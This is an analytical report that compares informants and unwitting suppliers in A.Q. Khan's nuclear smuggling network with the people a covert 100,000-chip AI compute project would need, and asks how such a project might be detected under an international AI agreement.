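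The judges thought these penalties, about a fifth of the maximum, were too light. They objected most to the leniency towards Friedrich, who had brought his sons into the business. They accepted the bargain because so much evidence was gone that a full trial might have failed. The shredding therefore eventually helped the Tinners, but the brothers had already spent years in custody.

### The outcomes compared

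| Person | What he gave, and when | Time held | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urs Tinner | Information to the CIA, from 2000 or 2003 | 4.2 years | Convicted in 2012; no further prison |
| Marco Tinner | Information to the CIA, by June 2003 | 2.4 years | Convicted in 2012; no further prison |
| Friedrich Tinner | Information to the CIA, by June 2003 | 5 months | Two-year suspended sentence in 2012 |
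| B.S.A. Tahir | An account of the network to Malaysian police by February 2004; later, evidence for German and South African investigators | 4 years | No charge; American sanctions from 2009 to 2019 |
| A.Q. Khan | A confession to Pakistan in February 2004, withdrawn in 2008 | About 5 years, under house arrest | Pardon; American sanctions in 2009 |
| Johan Meyer | An agreement to testify against Wisser and Geiges, September 2004 | About a week | Charges withdrawn |
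| Gerhard Wisser | Denials in 2004; a guilty plea and a promise to cooperate in 2007 | Custody, then house arrest, before trial | 18 years, all suspended; three years' supervision; €2.8 million and 6 million rand confiscated |
| Daniel Geiges | A guilty plea in 2008 | Custody, then house arrest, before trial | 13 years, all suspended |
| Gotthard Lerch | A confession about his own role, October 2008 | 22 months | Five and a half years, with no further prison; €3.5 million payment |

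People who talked earlier did not spend less time in custody. Urs had been helping the CIA since at least June 2003, yet he was in custody slightly longer than Tahir and more than twice as long as Lerch. Albright and Rietz call it ironic that the brothers, who had helped break up the network, "suffered some of the longest times in prison". They add that only Tahir's detention rivalled the brothers', although their own figures support this more for Urs than for Marco.

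The comparison is crude because the cases went through different legal systems and the crimes differed in seriousness. Malaysia could hold suspects without charge, and Swiss courts allowed very long detention during investigations. The Tinners had also supplied Khan for decades, and they refused to tell the Swiss where any other copies of the weapon designs might be. Someone who had done less and told the authorities everything might reasonably expect better treatment.

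### What would a later participant learn?

A supplier thinking about coming forward would probably notice which officials could keep their promises. Meyer dealt with the prosecutors who had charged him and could drop the charges, but the Tinners dealt with the CIA, which had no authority over Swiss prosecutors. Albright wrote in 2008 that the agency had apparently promised, without properly understanding the Swiss justice system, to help keep the Tinners out of jail. The judges in 2012 also pointed out that the family's work for the Americans was itself an offence under Swiss law.

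The supplier might conclude that approaching a prosecutor at home is safer than approaching a foreign intelligence service. But Meyer's case would give the supplier little reason to come forward early, because Meyer made his bargain only after the police had found the plant and still received the best treatment of anyone in the table. Staying silent might look even safer, since most of the people around Khan never faced a court.

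Albright and Rietz are more hopeful. They argue that the Tinners' conviction "creates greater deterrence against committing illicit nuclear trade", because Swiss prosecutors continued the case despite American pressure and their own government's destruction of evidence. An engineer deciding whether to join a smuggling network might well take into account that even a powerful foreign government could not keep the Tinners out of custody, and that the family had to admit publicly to helping a nuclear weapons programme.

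But the conviction came nine years after the BBC China was stopped, and Albright and Rietz acknowledge that most members of the network had hardly suffered adequate punishment. Deterrence depends on how likely someone is to be caught and convicted, so the Khan cases were a weak deterrent. They recognise this when they write that the challenge is to make such prosecutions universal.

Their argument also applies mainly to people who have not yet joined. The threat of prosecution can give someone already inside a network a reason to cooperate, as the Swiss judges believed it had for the Tinners, but only if he expects cooperation to reduce his punishment. If he expects to spend years in custody anyway, the threat gives him a reason to keep quiet.

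Albright and Rietz think the United States could have avoided much of this conflict by insisting from the start that the Tinners admit their guilt and cooperate fully with the Swiss, while asking for reduced sentences in return. They believe the case could then have ended quietly years earlier. Switzerland would still have had its convictions, and the brothers might have spent less time in custody.

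## How many participants turned before exposure, and why so few?

The Tinners are the only suppliers publicly known to have turned before governments exposed the network. Two of its customers, Iran and Libya, also gave information to outside authorities, and the other suppliers who talked did so after the police had reached them. The table lists each break in the case, and its last column gives a judgement about what would probably have happened without that break.

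| Break | Where it came from | Did a participant turn? | Evidence | Would the network probably have fallen without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of sales to Iran and North Korea, 1989–1998 | American intelligence; sources secret | None known | Good that the reports existed | Yes; nobody acted on them |
| Mapping of the network, 2000–2002 | Intercepted messages and human sources | Possibly Urs Tinner, recruited | Strong for interception, weak for Urs | Yes without Urs; no without any of this intelligence |
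| Discovery of Iran's centrifuges, 2002–2003 | An Iranian opposition group, then IAEA sampling | No | Strong | Yes |
| Iran's admission that it had used foreign middlemen, August–October 2003 | Iran's government, under pressure from inspectors | Yes, customer disclosure | Strong, but unclear whether Iran named Khan | Yes |
| Warning about SCOPE's shipment, August 2003 | An informant, a British tip or both | Probably Urs Tinner, recruited | Moderate: his own claim and unnamed officials | Yes; the services already knew of the Malaysian production |
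| Evidence shown to Musharraf, September 2003 | Papers the CIA had stolen from Khan | None known | Fairly good: Tenet's memoirs | Yes, but later |
| Seizure of the BBC China, October 2003 | German and Italian authorities, acting on the warning | No | Strong | Yes, but later |
| Libya's admissions, December 2003 | Libya's government | Yes, customer disclosure | Strong | The workshops, yes; Khan himself, perhaps not |
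| Tahir's account, by February 2004 | Malaysian police | Yes, after arrest | Strong that he talked, weaker on details | Yes; Khan had already confessed |
| Statements by Meyer, Wisser, Geiges and Lerch, 2004–2008 | Police raids and plea bargains | Yes, after arrest | Strong | Yes |

The intelligence services could probably have broken up the network without help from any supplier. American agencies put Khan under electronic surveillance in 2000 and soon confirmed their old suspicions about him, according to The Washington Times (2004). The newspaper also credited NSA eavesdropping with what a CIA official called a "breakthrough" in the talks with Libya. The judgement that the services didn't need a supplier's help is least secure for the years before 2002. The American commission rated human sources above technical ones, and if Urs was one of those sources, losing him might have delayed the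 operation while Libya went on receiving parts.

Khan's fall is harder to imagine without Libya. The intelligence services could have closed workshops in Malaysia and Dubai, but Pakistan's government protected Khan. Musharraf saw the stolen papers nearly three months before Libya's announcement and took no visible action against Khan in that time.

No supplier is known to have volunteered to inform on the network. Friedrich Tinner's account of his first contact with the CIA comes closest, but the agency more probably recruited the family. Libya approached MI6 unprompted, but it identified Khan as its source only after months of pressure.

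### A rough rate

The Tinners' case allows a very rough estimate of how often people in such a network turn. Albright and Rietz put the number of key people at 50 or more, and the dealings over Libya's centrifuges lasted about six years, from 1997 to 2003. The three Tinners acted together, so they count as one event. With 50 people over six years, that gives a rate of about one turning per 300 person-years.

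Suppose people turn independently and at a constant rate. The chance that at least one of *n* people turns within *t* years is then 1 − e^(−*nt*/300). For 50 people it is 1 − e^(−1/6), or about 15 per cent, in one year, and 1 − e^(−1), or about 63 per cent, in six. The six-year figure is well below 100 per cent because an event that happens once every six years on average will often not happen in a given six-year period.

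One event in six years gives a very uncertain estimate of how often participants turn. The 95 per cent Poisson interval, the range of average rates reasonably compatible with the number of events observed, runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 events over the six years. The chance of at least one participant turning in a given year could therefore be anywhere from about 0.4 per cent to 60 per cent.

The estimate of 50 people is loose, but the 15 per cent annual chance does not depend on it, because one event in six years gives the same figure whether the network had 30 key people or 100. The number of people matters only when someone applies the rate to a group of a different size. Ten people, for example, would have a chance of about 3 per cent a year. The choice of period matters more, because counting from the first big sale to Iran in 1987 gives 16 years instead of six and lowers the annual chance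 for the whole network to about 6 per cent.

No participant volunteered, so the chance of volunteering has to be estimated separately. Even if the chance that somebody would volunteer had been 39 per cent a year, there would still have been a one in 20 chance of six years passing without a volunteer. The network's history therefore doesn't establish that volunteering is rare, but it does show that nobody should count on it.

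### Why the rate is unreliable

People in the network did not make their decisions independently. Urs and Marco followed their father into the business and, by his account, into the arrangement with the CIA. Counting the three men separately would more than double the annual chance of turning, although the CIA would have gained no more than one family's knowledge.

The same events can also affect many suppliers at once. Tahir had fallen behind on his payments to the Tinners, and if he was short of money, he may have owed others too. An intelligence service that has recruited one supplier can use his information to put pressure on the next. Suppliers are therefore likely to turn in clusters, separated by long periods when nobody turns. For a given rate of turning per person, clustering lowers the chance that at least one person will turn.

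The rate also depends on the CIA's efforts, since the agency had to find the Tinners before it could recruit them. It might have recruited nobody with less effort, or several of Khan's partners with more. Applying the rate to another network assumes that an intelligence service of similar skill is looking for that network.

The Khan network is known only because governments exposed it. If informants help to expose networks, known networks will contain more informants than hidden ones. If only an informant could reveal a network, every known network would contain one, however rare informants were. Intelligence services had other ways of finding Khan, so the bias is weaker here, but it still makes turning look more common than it is.

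Secrecy may cause an error in the opposite direction, because the CIA conceals its informants and other participants may have turned without the public learning of it. Nobody knows how large either error is, so the calculation shows little more than that a network of this size can easily go several years without anyone turning.

### What did the unwitting suppliers know?

Many people who handled the network's goods did not know there was anything to report. According to the Royal Malaysia Police, the suppliers who probably knew they were making centrifuge parts were mostly Europeans who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s. Other suppliers did not know, the police said, because the parts resembled components for oil drilling, water treatment and other ordinary uses.

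The police considered everyone at SCOPE unwitting, because the staff believed Tahir's story that the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia's nuclear specialists had not recognised the seized parts from photographs either. The Atomic Energy Licensing Board wrote that the parts "could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components", and that nobody could identify their purpose without seeing much more of the assembly.

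This makes the machinists' ignorance believable, although the comparison is imperfect. The machinists had worked from the drawings and knew the exact dimensions, while the specialists had only photographs. But the specialists knew what the police suspected, and the machinists had no reason to think of centrifuges.

The police had an interest in clearing the company. The prime minister, Abdullah Ahmad Badawi, confirmed that his son Kamaluddin controlled Scomi Group, SCOPE's parent company, according to The Star. He said he had told the police to investigate without fear or favour, and that he was happy with their finding that no company in Malaysia could produce a centrifuge for nuclear weapons. That finding does not settle whether anyone at SCOPE knew the factory was making parts for one.

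The police account also contains discrepancies. It gives the number of part types as 14 in one passage and 12 in another. The delivery note for the consignment that Urs Tinner redirected in Dubai is dated 1 August 2002, four months before the first of SCOPE's four recorded shipments. The date may be a clerical error, or there may have been an earlier delivery that the police did not count.

SCOPE's managers had more reason than the machinists to ask questions, but also more reason not to. Tahir's order was worth about 13 million ringgit, slightly more than the company's reported turnover for all of 2002. Tahir reportedly said later that senior figures at Scomi had known where the parts were going, but he was suing them for 75 million ringgit around that time. The United States imposed sanctions on Scomi's chief executive in 2009 and lifted them in 2011 after he contested them. No court has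 decided what the managers knew. There is good evidence that the machinists were ignorant, but much weaker evidence that the managers were.

### Why did those who knew keep quiet?

Unlike SCOPE's machinists, the Tinners had known since 1998 or 1999 what Libya wanted the goods for, but they told no authority at the time. They stayed silent for perhaps a year or two if the CIA recruited Urs in 2000, and for four or five years if the family's cooperation began in 2003.

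Money is the most obvious reason. Some suppliers had drawn an income from the trade for much of their working lives. The Washington Institute's *Musharraf's Mess* reports that Peter Griffin appeared on the front page of the Financial Times in August 1979, after his small trading company tried to buy inverters for Pakistan. Inverters supply the controlled-frequency electricity that an enrichment plant needs to run its centrifuges. The publicity evidently did not end the business, since Griffin told the New York Times after the network came to light that he had been supplying Pakistan for two decades.

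*Project Butter Factory*, a report by the Transnational Institute, a research and campaigning group in Amsterdam, describes the pursuit of profit in perhaps a thousand companies. It also emphasises personal loyalty, especially Khan's friendship with Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman he had met as a student. According to the report, people in the trade justified it to themselves by arguing that countries may legitimately rely on nuclear weapons for security.

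Some participants may have sincerely held that belief, but others sold to customers who don't fit it. In 1990 Friedrich Tinner sent goods to Iraq's centrifuge programme, but the Jordanian authorities impounded them because of the UN embargo. Albright and Rietz add that members of the network, perhaps including the Tinners, supplied India's centrifuge programme. Someone who sold to both India and Pakistan was probably not acting out of sympathy for either.

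Khan's closest colleagues in Pakistan, by contrast, belonged to a state programme. One who objected to the foreign sales had no independent authority at home to approach, and telling a foreign government would have looked like treason. He might also have been unsure whether the sales were authorised, as Khan later claimed they were.

Weak export laws also discouraged reporting because a supplier who became suspicious often had no offence to report. For example, Frank Allaun, a British member of parliament, warned the Department of Trade that Emerson, a firm in Swindon, was making inverters for Pakistan's nuclear programme. The trade secretary, Edmund Dell, replied in 1978 that he had not approved the sale but that the firm needed a licence only if the goods were on the official control list (Hansard (1978)). Nonproarchive's *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023), a summary of a British government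 file, reports that Emerson refused to give up the £1.25 million contract for 12 large inverters.

The government put inverters of this kind on the list on 9 November 1978. Allaun told parliament the following July that a third of the order had gone to Pakistan before the listing (Hansard (1979)). The rest was finished and still in the factory. The National Security Archive, an American research group that publishes declassified documents, says more needs to be learned about how the British discovered the order. An employee, a competitor or an intelligence service could have raised the alarm, so the episode cannot count as a case of volunteering.

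Malaysian law had a similar gap 25 years later. The country's Atomic Energy Licensing Act did not control the parts that SCOPE made, and Malaysia had not yet signed the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information about nuclear equipment. A worried machinist who went to the authorities in 2002 might well have received the same answer as Allaun.

### Frits Veerman's warnings

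Frits Veerman, a technical photographer who worked with Khan at the Urenco subcontractor FDO, spoke up unprompted in the 1970s, when Khan was stealing designs in the Netherlands. He does not belong in the rate above, because he was not in business with Khan and had left the firm long before the sales to Libya.

The Ministerie van BZK's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memo by lawyers at the Dutch interior ministry, reconstructs what Veerman did. In mid-1975, by Veerman's account, Khan asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. Veerman telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously that year and told a director's secretary he suspected a foreign colleague, then called again when nothing seemed to happen. The lawyers could not establish whether he gave Khan's name. In 1976 he raised the matter with his supervisor during a car journey, but only in general terms, because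 he knew the supervisor got on well with Khan.

Veerman gave the parent company's management a specific account in September 1976, nine months after Khan had left for Pakistan. An official from the BVD, the Dutch security service, also attended the meeting. In mid-1977 Veerman showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of secret material. He later told the BVD that a director had repeatedly asked for the letter and that he had refused to hand it over. The director had warned that the letter would be dangerous for FDO if the police got it, and said it would be better to burn it.

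That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing too little work. He lost his job on 1 July 1978.

FDO had reason to fear the letter. A lawyer who had represented the company recalled that investigators in the early 1980s were looking into parts it had sent to Pakistan at Khan's request. If FDO did send them, Veerman had been reporting his suspicions to one of Khan's suppliers.

In 1986 the national ombudsman found that Veerman's dismissal was not directly connected with the information he had given to the BVD. In July 2020, however, the Dutch whistleblowers' authority considered it plausible that reporting his suspicions had led to a change in his duties and then to his dismissal, as the interior minister acknowledged in answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2020), the lower house of parliament. The two findings can both be right, because the ombudsman was judging the BVD's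 conduct and the authority was judging the employer's.

Some of Veerman's complaints about the government are harder to confirm. He estimated that the BVD and the police had questioned him about 30 times, and said they had searched his home. The Ministerie van BZK found evidence of three conversations with the BVD and none of a search. But the government was examining its own conduct, and the criminal file on Khan had disappeared by 2005, so the lack of records is weak evidence against his claims. Veerman's accounts also varied. In 1980 he told the police that he had informed his superiors about Khan's interest in centrifuges while Khan was still at FDO, but a 1979 government inquiry had dated his warning to September 1976.

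Veerman died in February 2021. Transparency International Nederland (2023), an anti-corruption group that supported him, points out that he never received compensation or an apology for his treatment. In December 2021, the ministry's lawyers called his vigilance praiseworthy but concluded that there was no legal basis for paying his family.

Veerman's dismissal may have taught colleagues at FDO to keep quiet, but there is no evidence that Khan's later suppliers knew about it. It is also unclear how much a better response to his warnings would have achieved. Dirk van Delft, who wrote a book about the affair, doubts that the Netherlands could have stopped Khan by taking Veerman seriously, though he thinks better intelligence work by the BVD might have. The dates partly support him, since the company had received only anonymous calls before Khan left with the blueprints. But Khan went on buying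 equipment in Europe for years. Veerman had letters that might have helped investigators follow the trade, and the BVD did not collect them until July 1979.

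## Who would have to take part in a covert AI compute project, and what would they know?

A hidden cluster of 100,000 AI chips would involve chip makers, equipment suppliers, builders, an electricity supplier, and the people who run the machines and train models on them. Most would know only that somebody was building or using a data centre, which is ordinary. Far fewer would know that the project broke an AI agreement. Similarly, in Khan's network, partners such as the Tinners knew what Libya wanted, but SCOPE's machinists did not.

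### A cluster of 100,000 chips

AI chips often come eight to a server, so 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 servers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that Colossus, a cluster owned by the American company xAI, needed about 300 megawatts (MW) in March 2025 for about 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that ratio, 100,000 chips would draw 150 MW, as much as 125,000 American households. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gave a figure of about 130 MW, based on the manufacturer's figures for servers with the H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. Cooling and other supporting equipment could account for the difference.

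That is a lot of electricity for one site. According to Pilz and colleagues, the first AI supercomputers to need more than 100 MW appeared only in 2024, but the power needs of the largest systems have been doubling every year.

At this scale, the project would need a source of electricity, builders to prepare the site, suppliers of cooling and electrical equipment, and staff to install and maintain the servers. It would also need researchers if it aims to train a model. It would not need brokers if it bought its chips directly, or a cloud company if it had its own site. It is less clear whether chip makers would have to take part, because they may have sold the chips before the agreement existed and would then have only an old sales record.

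The purchase would be much simpler than Libya's, because the project could buy 12,500 finished servers instead of having parts made in many workshops.

### The parties and their counterparts

The table's entries on what people would know draw partly on *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which lists the kinds of employee likely to have information about undeclared computing. The entries on replacement are rough judgements, and the matches with the Khan network are loose.

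| Party | What it would probably know | How easily replaced | Who could reach it | Nearest match in the Khan network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Its direct customers and the number of chips | Very hard | United States or China | Khan, as the source of the designs |
| Chip factory | How many chips it made, and for which designer | Very hard | Mainly Taiwan; also the United States and China | SCOPE, though Khan could replace it |
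| Memory maker | How much memory it sold to chip makers | Very hard | South Korea and the United States | Bikar, which sold aluminium |
| Server assembler | The number of servers and the delivery address | Moderately hard | The country where it works | The Turkish workshops that assembled motors |
| Brokers and shippers | The stated buyer and destination, and perhaps that the papers are false | Easy | Countries along the route | Tahir |
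| Builders | The location, size and electrical capacity of the site | Fairly easy | The host country | None; Libya's plant never got that far |
| Power and cooling suppliers | The load and when it starts | Hard for a grid operator, easier for equipment makers | The host country and the equipment makers' own | Lerch, Meyer and Alguadis |
| Cloud company, if used | The customer's account and how much it rents | Fairly easy for small amounts, harder for 100,000 chips | Its home country and the data centre's | None |
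| Operating staff | How many chips are running, and perhaps for whom | Moderately hard | The host country | Urs Tinner, who set up SCOPE's machines |
| AI researchers | What they are training | Hard | The host country, unless they travel | Libya's own specialists |
| Officials and managers | The whole project | They are its leaders | The host country | The Libyans who dealt with Khan |

The chip makers would be hardest to replace, but they would know little about a breach. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few there are. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. In Khan's network, the manufacturers were easier to replace because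 his partners could find new workshops, but the designs came from one source.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay about a proposed agreement between the United States and China, is probably right that a few governments acting together could count nearly every new chip. It calls control of new chips "easy" because so few companies design or make them, and says all of these companies are in the two countries or in "client states kept on very short leashes". This underestimates the politics, because Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have their own industries to protect and would have to cooperate with any agreement that depended on inspecting their factories.

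Chips already sold are harder to follow. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research institute that counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these and leave roughly a million unaccounted for. The 100,000 chips in the example would be about a tenth of that remainder and half of one per cent of the total.

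Knowing who owns the chips is also not enough to locate them. Epoch had located sites holding only about 15 per cent of the chips, though it had looked only for large sites.

Brokers and shippers would have the same kind of knowledge as Tahir's staff in Dubai. They would handle the papers, and anyone who falsified a destination would know that something was wrong, even without knowing what the chips were for. *Signals in the Noise*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative report on nuclear smuggling, points out that smugglers use front companies and forged documents but still depend on legitimate trade, finance and transport systems, where they leave traces. Chip smugglers should leave traces too, because shipping servers requires carriers, insurers and banks, just as shipping centrifuge parts does.

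Builders and power suppliers would see the project. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that satellite images can show when workers clear the land and finish the roofs, and how many cooling units a data centre has. A contractor on the site would know much more. Supplying the power can also involve authorities in another jurisdiction. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that xAI's second Colossus site is in Tennessee, but the company put the gas turbines for it across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch uses permits for such turbines to estimate how much computing a site has.

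Builders can reveal a site even if none of them talks. Defense One (2021) reported that analysts were following Iran's construction of a centrifuge assembly hall inside a mountain at Natanz. Satellites could not see into the hall, so the analysts used software to track the construction workers around it. They estimated that Iran was 18 to 24 months from finishing. But they already knew where to look, and learning that is the harder part of finding a secret site.

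Suppliers of power and cooling equipment would do much the same job as Lerch and Meyer but would probably know less about the project. A maker of transformers or chillers has many ordinary customers, so its records would show an order's size and delivery address but probably not its purpose.

### How many people would know?

Published figures cover only parts of the workforce. Baker and colleagues counted the people whom three AI developers had named as contributors to their models:

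| Model | Core contributors | All named contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies defined "contributor" differently, and the lists probably leave out suppliers' staff and the people who built and maintained the data centres. OpenAI's figures also exclude Microsoft, which provided the computing. Baker and colleagues do not estimate the total for a covert project.

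However, the lists may overstate how many people would have to know about a breach. A secret team could skip some of the work a commercial developer does to make a product it can sell, and it could reuse published methods. Baker and colleagues also expect AI systems to take over more of the engineering, which would reduce the number of possible informants. They think a project would still involve some people, including leaders, builders and maintenance staff.

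According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. But it had to create a new industry, while a covert AI project could buy most of what it needed. The number of people who train a model is a better guide to how many would have detailed knowledge. That number ranges from 85 to about 1,250 on the developers' lists.

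Even the low end of that range exceeds the roughly 50 key people Albright and Rietz counted in Khan's network, but the larger number does not make a leak more likely. Khan's key people were business partners in several countries, and some were owed money. The researchers in a covert AI project might all work for one employer in one country, and that employer could vet them, watch them and pay them on time. Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of relying on insiders "unclear" because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

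### How likely is somebody to find the site?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 MW, roughly enough to run 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. The 100,000-chip example has ten times as many chips. Their conclusion rests on a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed four smaller ones.

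They acknowledge that this threshold rests on a single piece of open research. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But after recognising a large data centre, inspectors would still have to work out whether it held AI chips and whether its owner had declared it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which probably leaves some out. Inspectors could feasibly check that many if governments allowed it.

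Deliberate concealment makes the estimate much less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide, but that nobody could rule one out with full confidence. They do not estimate the probability of detection. Most of the eight proposals for AI agreements that they review do not rely on satellites alone. Six include satellite surveillance, and five include protection for whistleblowers.

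The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has estimated how much computing a state could hide. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's wider proposal to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's view that the United States and China could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, partly through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The essay's author wrote some of the plan, so the essay is not an independent check.

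A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the group, quotes the estimate in more detail. The estimate gives an 80 per cent chance that a competent Chinese effort could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. It assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement starts and that the United States carries out the plan competently. The post's author says members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

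The middle estimate was equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. If that is at most 1.4 per cent of the world stock, the group must be assuming a stock of more than 100 million, about five times Epoch's count of 20.2 million. The same percentages of Epoch's count would be about 20,000 to 280,000 chips, so a 100,000-chip project falls within the range the group thinks a state might obtain.

This is consistent with Koopmanschap and Barten, because the AI Futures estimate is about obtaining chips without leaving conclusive proof, and a government might have strong suspicions long before it had proof. The British and American governments strongly suspected Libya but lacked conclusive proof until the seizure of the BBC China. Both estimates depend on assumptions that nobody has tested against a real attempt to hide a large AI cluster.

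### Ordinary goods and unwitting suppliers

SCOPE's parts looked harmless because hardly anyone could recognise them. A supplier would easily recognise AI servers but still see nothing wrong with an order for them, because thousands of lawful customers buy the same equipment. A covert project might therefore have a higher proportion of unwitting suppliers than Khan's network did.

Secrecy would not necessarily make contractors suspicious either, since a client that conceals its name and demands silence may be a large technology company. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposed data centres in 14 American states. In most cases, local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies. Because of these agreements, according to five local politicians, each from a different county,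 they could not tell voters what they knew.

An AI agreement could make the ordinary knowledge of such people more useful. Baker and colleagues point out that an employee who is unaware of any violation may still know something that contradicts an official declaration. An electrician who had worked on the example site would know that it could draw about 150 MW, which would be evidence of a breach if the government had declared a site of 20 MW or no site at all. A SCOPE machinist's knowledge could not have been checked against a declaration, because nobody had to declare aluminium casings.

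But someone would have to question workers such as the electrician to learn what they know. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose interviews partly to help track supply chains and data centre construction. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests combining scattered information about data centres, much as banks and regulators do to catch money launderers. In the Khan case, SCOPE's staff and delivery notes became useful only after the Malaysian police went to the factory. Unwitting suppliers to an AI project would probably also help by providing records and answering questions, rather than by coming forward.

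### A state that relies on its own firms

Libya depended on foreign suppliers, and the CIA recruited the Tinners from among them. A state that could make its own chips and build its own data centres could keep everyone with detailed knowledge under its own laws. Foreign police could not arrest those people and offer them a deal, as the South Africans did with Meyer.

China comes closest to this outside the United States. The Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* describes China's efforts over the past decade to become self-reliant in chip design and manufacturing, with Huawei among the companies still doing well. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a national network, launched in 2022, that pools computing power across the country much as a grid pools electricity. The network is lawful and public, but it shows how much computing power a government can coordinate without involving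 anyone abroad.

Complete independence from foreign suppliers is still difficult. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of procurement documents that China's armed forces published over three years, and found that they were acquiring advanced American chips. If even the military buys from abroad, a secret project might want to as well, which would again involve foreign suppliers. The documents also show that state buyers leave records, though a government would be unlikely to publish those of a project that broke a treaty.

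Most other states do not have this option. The chip designers and factories named in *Introducing Plan A* are in the United States, China and Taiwan, so a government elsewhere would have to import its chips or already have them. The objection therefore applies mainly to the United States and China, the two countries whose compliance would matter most.

The Khan case offers little reassurance about those two. The nearest equivalent to a state project was Khan's laboratory in Pakistan, and there is no public evidence that anyone there became an informant before the network was exposed. The Tinners worked outside Pakistan's and Libya's control. Baker and colleagues argue that whistleblower programmes work best if the state under inspection lets inspectors meet its employees regularly. A government that had decided to cheat might refuse, although refusing would itself be suspicious.

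If a state uses only its own people, the two more plausible ways the project could be exposed from within are that a foreign intelligence service recruits a participant or that the government discloses it. Foreign pressure helped bring about Libya's disclosure, but the United States and China would be much harder to isolate.

### Rented computing

A project could also rent computing from a company abroad. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) warns that cloud services increase the risk of advanced computing "leakage" into China from data centres elsewhere. The customer would not need its own brokers, builders or power supplier. The people doing that work would be employed by a lawful data centre and would have nothing to report.

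The cloud company would replace them as the main outside participant. It would know which account was paying, how many chips the customer used and when. It would almost certainly notice a customer using 100,000 chips, although it might not know who was behind the account or what the computing was for. It would also answer to at least one government other than the customer's, so an outside authority could reach it more easily than a state's own data centre.

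Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could probably detect customers who split or alter their work to avoid regulation, given realistic assumptions about what the companies can see. A company still has to look, and a government has to require it to report what it finds. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would make computing providers check who their customers are.

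Renting compute therefore reduces the number of people who might report the project but leaves more of the evidence with one company. If that company is honest, its records could expose the project even if no insider reports it. Renting offers investigators no advantage if the customer's own government controls the company.

### Months instead of years

Libya's dealings with Khan over centrifuges lasted about six years, but an AI project might train a forbidden model in a few months. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as the use of thousands of chips for several months. If people turn informant at a constant rate, fewer are likely to do so during a shorter project.

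Training comes last, however, after people have obtained the chips, prepared the building and installed the servers. A crew installing 125 servers a day would need 100 days for all 12,500, and AI Futures assumes that chip diversion would begin a year before the agreement. People would be learning about the project throughout this time, although many of the early participants would be unwitting suppliers.

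How long the project lasts also depends on its goal. *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's calculation that a state with 1.5 per cent of the world's computing would need more than a decade to reach an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. That figure assumes an agreement that slows the spread of new methods as well as controlling chips, so the project could take much less time if the covert team learned better methods. A project that needed only a single training run above a permitted limit could finish soon after the cluster was ready.

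An informant who came forward after such a run might still reveal the site, the chips and the people responsible. But removing the equipment, as the Americans did in Libya, would not undo the breach, because a trained model is a set of computer files. Like the centrifuge drawings that Khan's network passed on electronically, those files could already have been copied by the time anyone knew to look for them.

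## How have known diversions of AI chips come to light?

People have smuggled AI chips to China in breach of American export controls, and the way investigators discovered the smuggling provides a rough test of what the Khan case suggests.

The test is imperfect because these diversions broke one country's law, not an AI agreement. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send its most advanced AI chips to China, whether directly or through another country. China never agreed to this rule, so a Chinese buyer isn't breaking a commitment its government made, whereas Libya had signed the NPT. Even so, chip smugglers need brokers, shippers and warehouses, and so would a covert AI project that imported its chips.

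The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) reports 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling under the Trump administration. The six cases below only partly overlap with those investigations, since they include one from Taiwan and one from Singapore. Most of the charges are still unproven.

### A teardown and a suspicious customer

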